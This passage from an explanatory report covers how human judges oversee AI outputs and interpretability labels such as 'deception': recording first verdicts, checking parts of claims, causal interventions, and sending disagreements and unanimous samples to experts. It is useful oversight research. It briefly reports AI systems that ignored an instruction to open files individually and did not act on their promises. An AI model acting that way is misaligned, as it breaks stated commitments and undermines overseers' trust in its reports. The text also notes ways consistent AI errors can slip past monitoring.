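Results on known cases can also help judges decide when to trust an AI. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 people that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them its record on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. An overseer could likewise record how often an automated judge was right about abstract labels, as well as labels overall.

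Researchers need to know the right answers to make control items, which becomes difficult when the AI can answer questions that they can't. One solution is to choose judges who know less than the available experts. Recchia and colleagues did this with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, using answers that experts had confirmed. Such tests can show whether a procedure helps people judge work beyond their own knowledge, but not whether it will still help when the questions are beyond the experts too.

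Another precaution is to have judges record a verdict before they see the AI's. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a trade news article on research in *Nature Medicine*, reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. But in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, people gave their own estimate first and still moved towards wrong answers. In the first study they started at only 55% accuracy, so they had little reason to keep their first answer.

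Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern among the students with visual puzzles. The students' odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale. A first verdict may therefore protect judges who have some basis for it more than judges who are guessing. But confident people also resisted correct advice.

Recording first verdicts is worthwhile even if judges change them later. Agreement between the first verdicts can't come from the AI's answer, because nobody had seen it. If two judges agree on 65% of labels before seeing the answer and 95% afterwards, the overseer knows that most of the increase came from a common source.

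### Smaller claims and tests on the model

The evidence so far that dividing a claim into parts makes it easier to check is discouraging. Some of the freelancers received a list of questions meant to divide the claim this way. Experts judged only about 40% of those questions likely to guide a non-expert's research usefully. In the first group of 67 freelancers, people with the list did slightly worse than people without it (72% against 74%). In a second group of 39, who had revised instructions and earned a bonus for right answers, the list made no significant difference.

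Recchia and colleagues also tried automatic checking. A language model divided its answer into facts, software checked each fact against search results, and the model then gave a final verdict. This was no more accurate than asking the model directly.

Choosing better parts to check might still help. If an answer contains five claims and the error is in the fifth, a judge who confirms the first four learns nothing about the error and may become more confident in the answer. Judges should spend their time on the part that would change the verdict if it were wrong. For the label "deception", that part might be the claim that the speaker knew the truth.

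Researchers can get evidence that is not in the passages by turning a feature up or switching it off and observing what the model does. If a "deception" feature contributes to lying, switching it off should make the model lie less often. The passages alone may not reveal this effect, since Liu and colleagues found that a feature's inputs and outputs often differ in meaning.

An intervention can also change a model's surroundings. When Shin removed the tools that let AI systems process files in bulk, the share that followed the instruction to open files individually rose from 0% to 75%. This showed that the available tools were a large part of why the systems had not followed the instruction, which judges could not have learned by reading the systems' promises.

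These results show that interventions can reveal things about a model, but not that they make human verdicts about explanations more accurate. Someone still has to decide whether a changed response counts as a lie, and judges can make the same mistakes about that too. A useful experiment would have two groups of judges check labels that include some known faults, with one group seeing only the passages and the other also seeing the intervention results.

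### Disagreement as a reason to look again

When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so it makes sense to send those items to someone with more time or knowledge. The Google DeepMind study supports this, because it used a form of agreement to measure confidence. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and calculated how many of the remaining verdicts matched the most common one. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain, when they sent people the sentences with the least agreement.

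This method can't find mistakes that the AI makes consistently. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. People checked 280 sentences, including about 111 of these. No one checked the other 125, more than half, because the AI's verdicts on them mostly agreed. Even in the best result, 91.3%, these 125 made up about three quarters of the remaining mistakes.

Human judges can also be wrong when they are unanimous. An overseer should therefore send experts a random sample of unanimous verdicts along with the disagreements. The experts should not know that the earlier judges agreed, and they should have evidence that the judges lacked, such as weak activations or an action log. If they recheck 100 unanimous verdicts and find no mistakes, up to about 3% of the rest could still be wrong, and more if the experts share the judges' errors.
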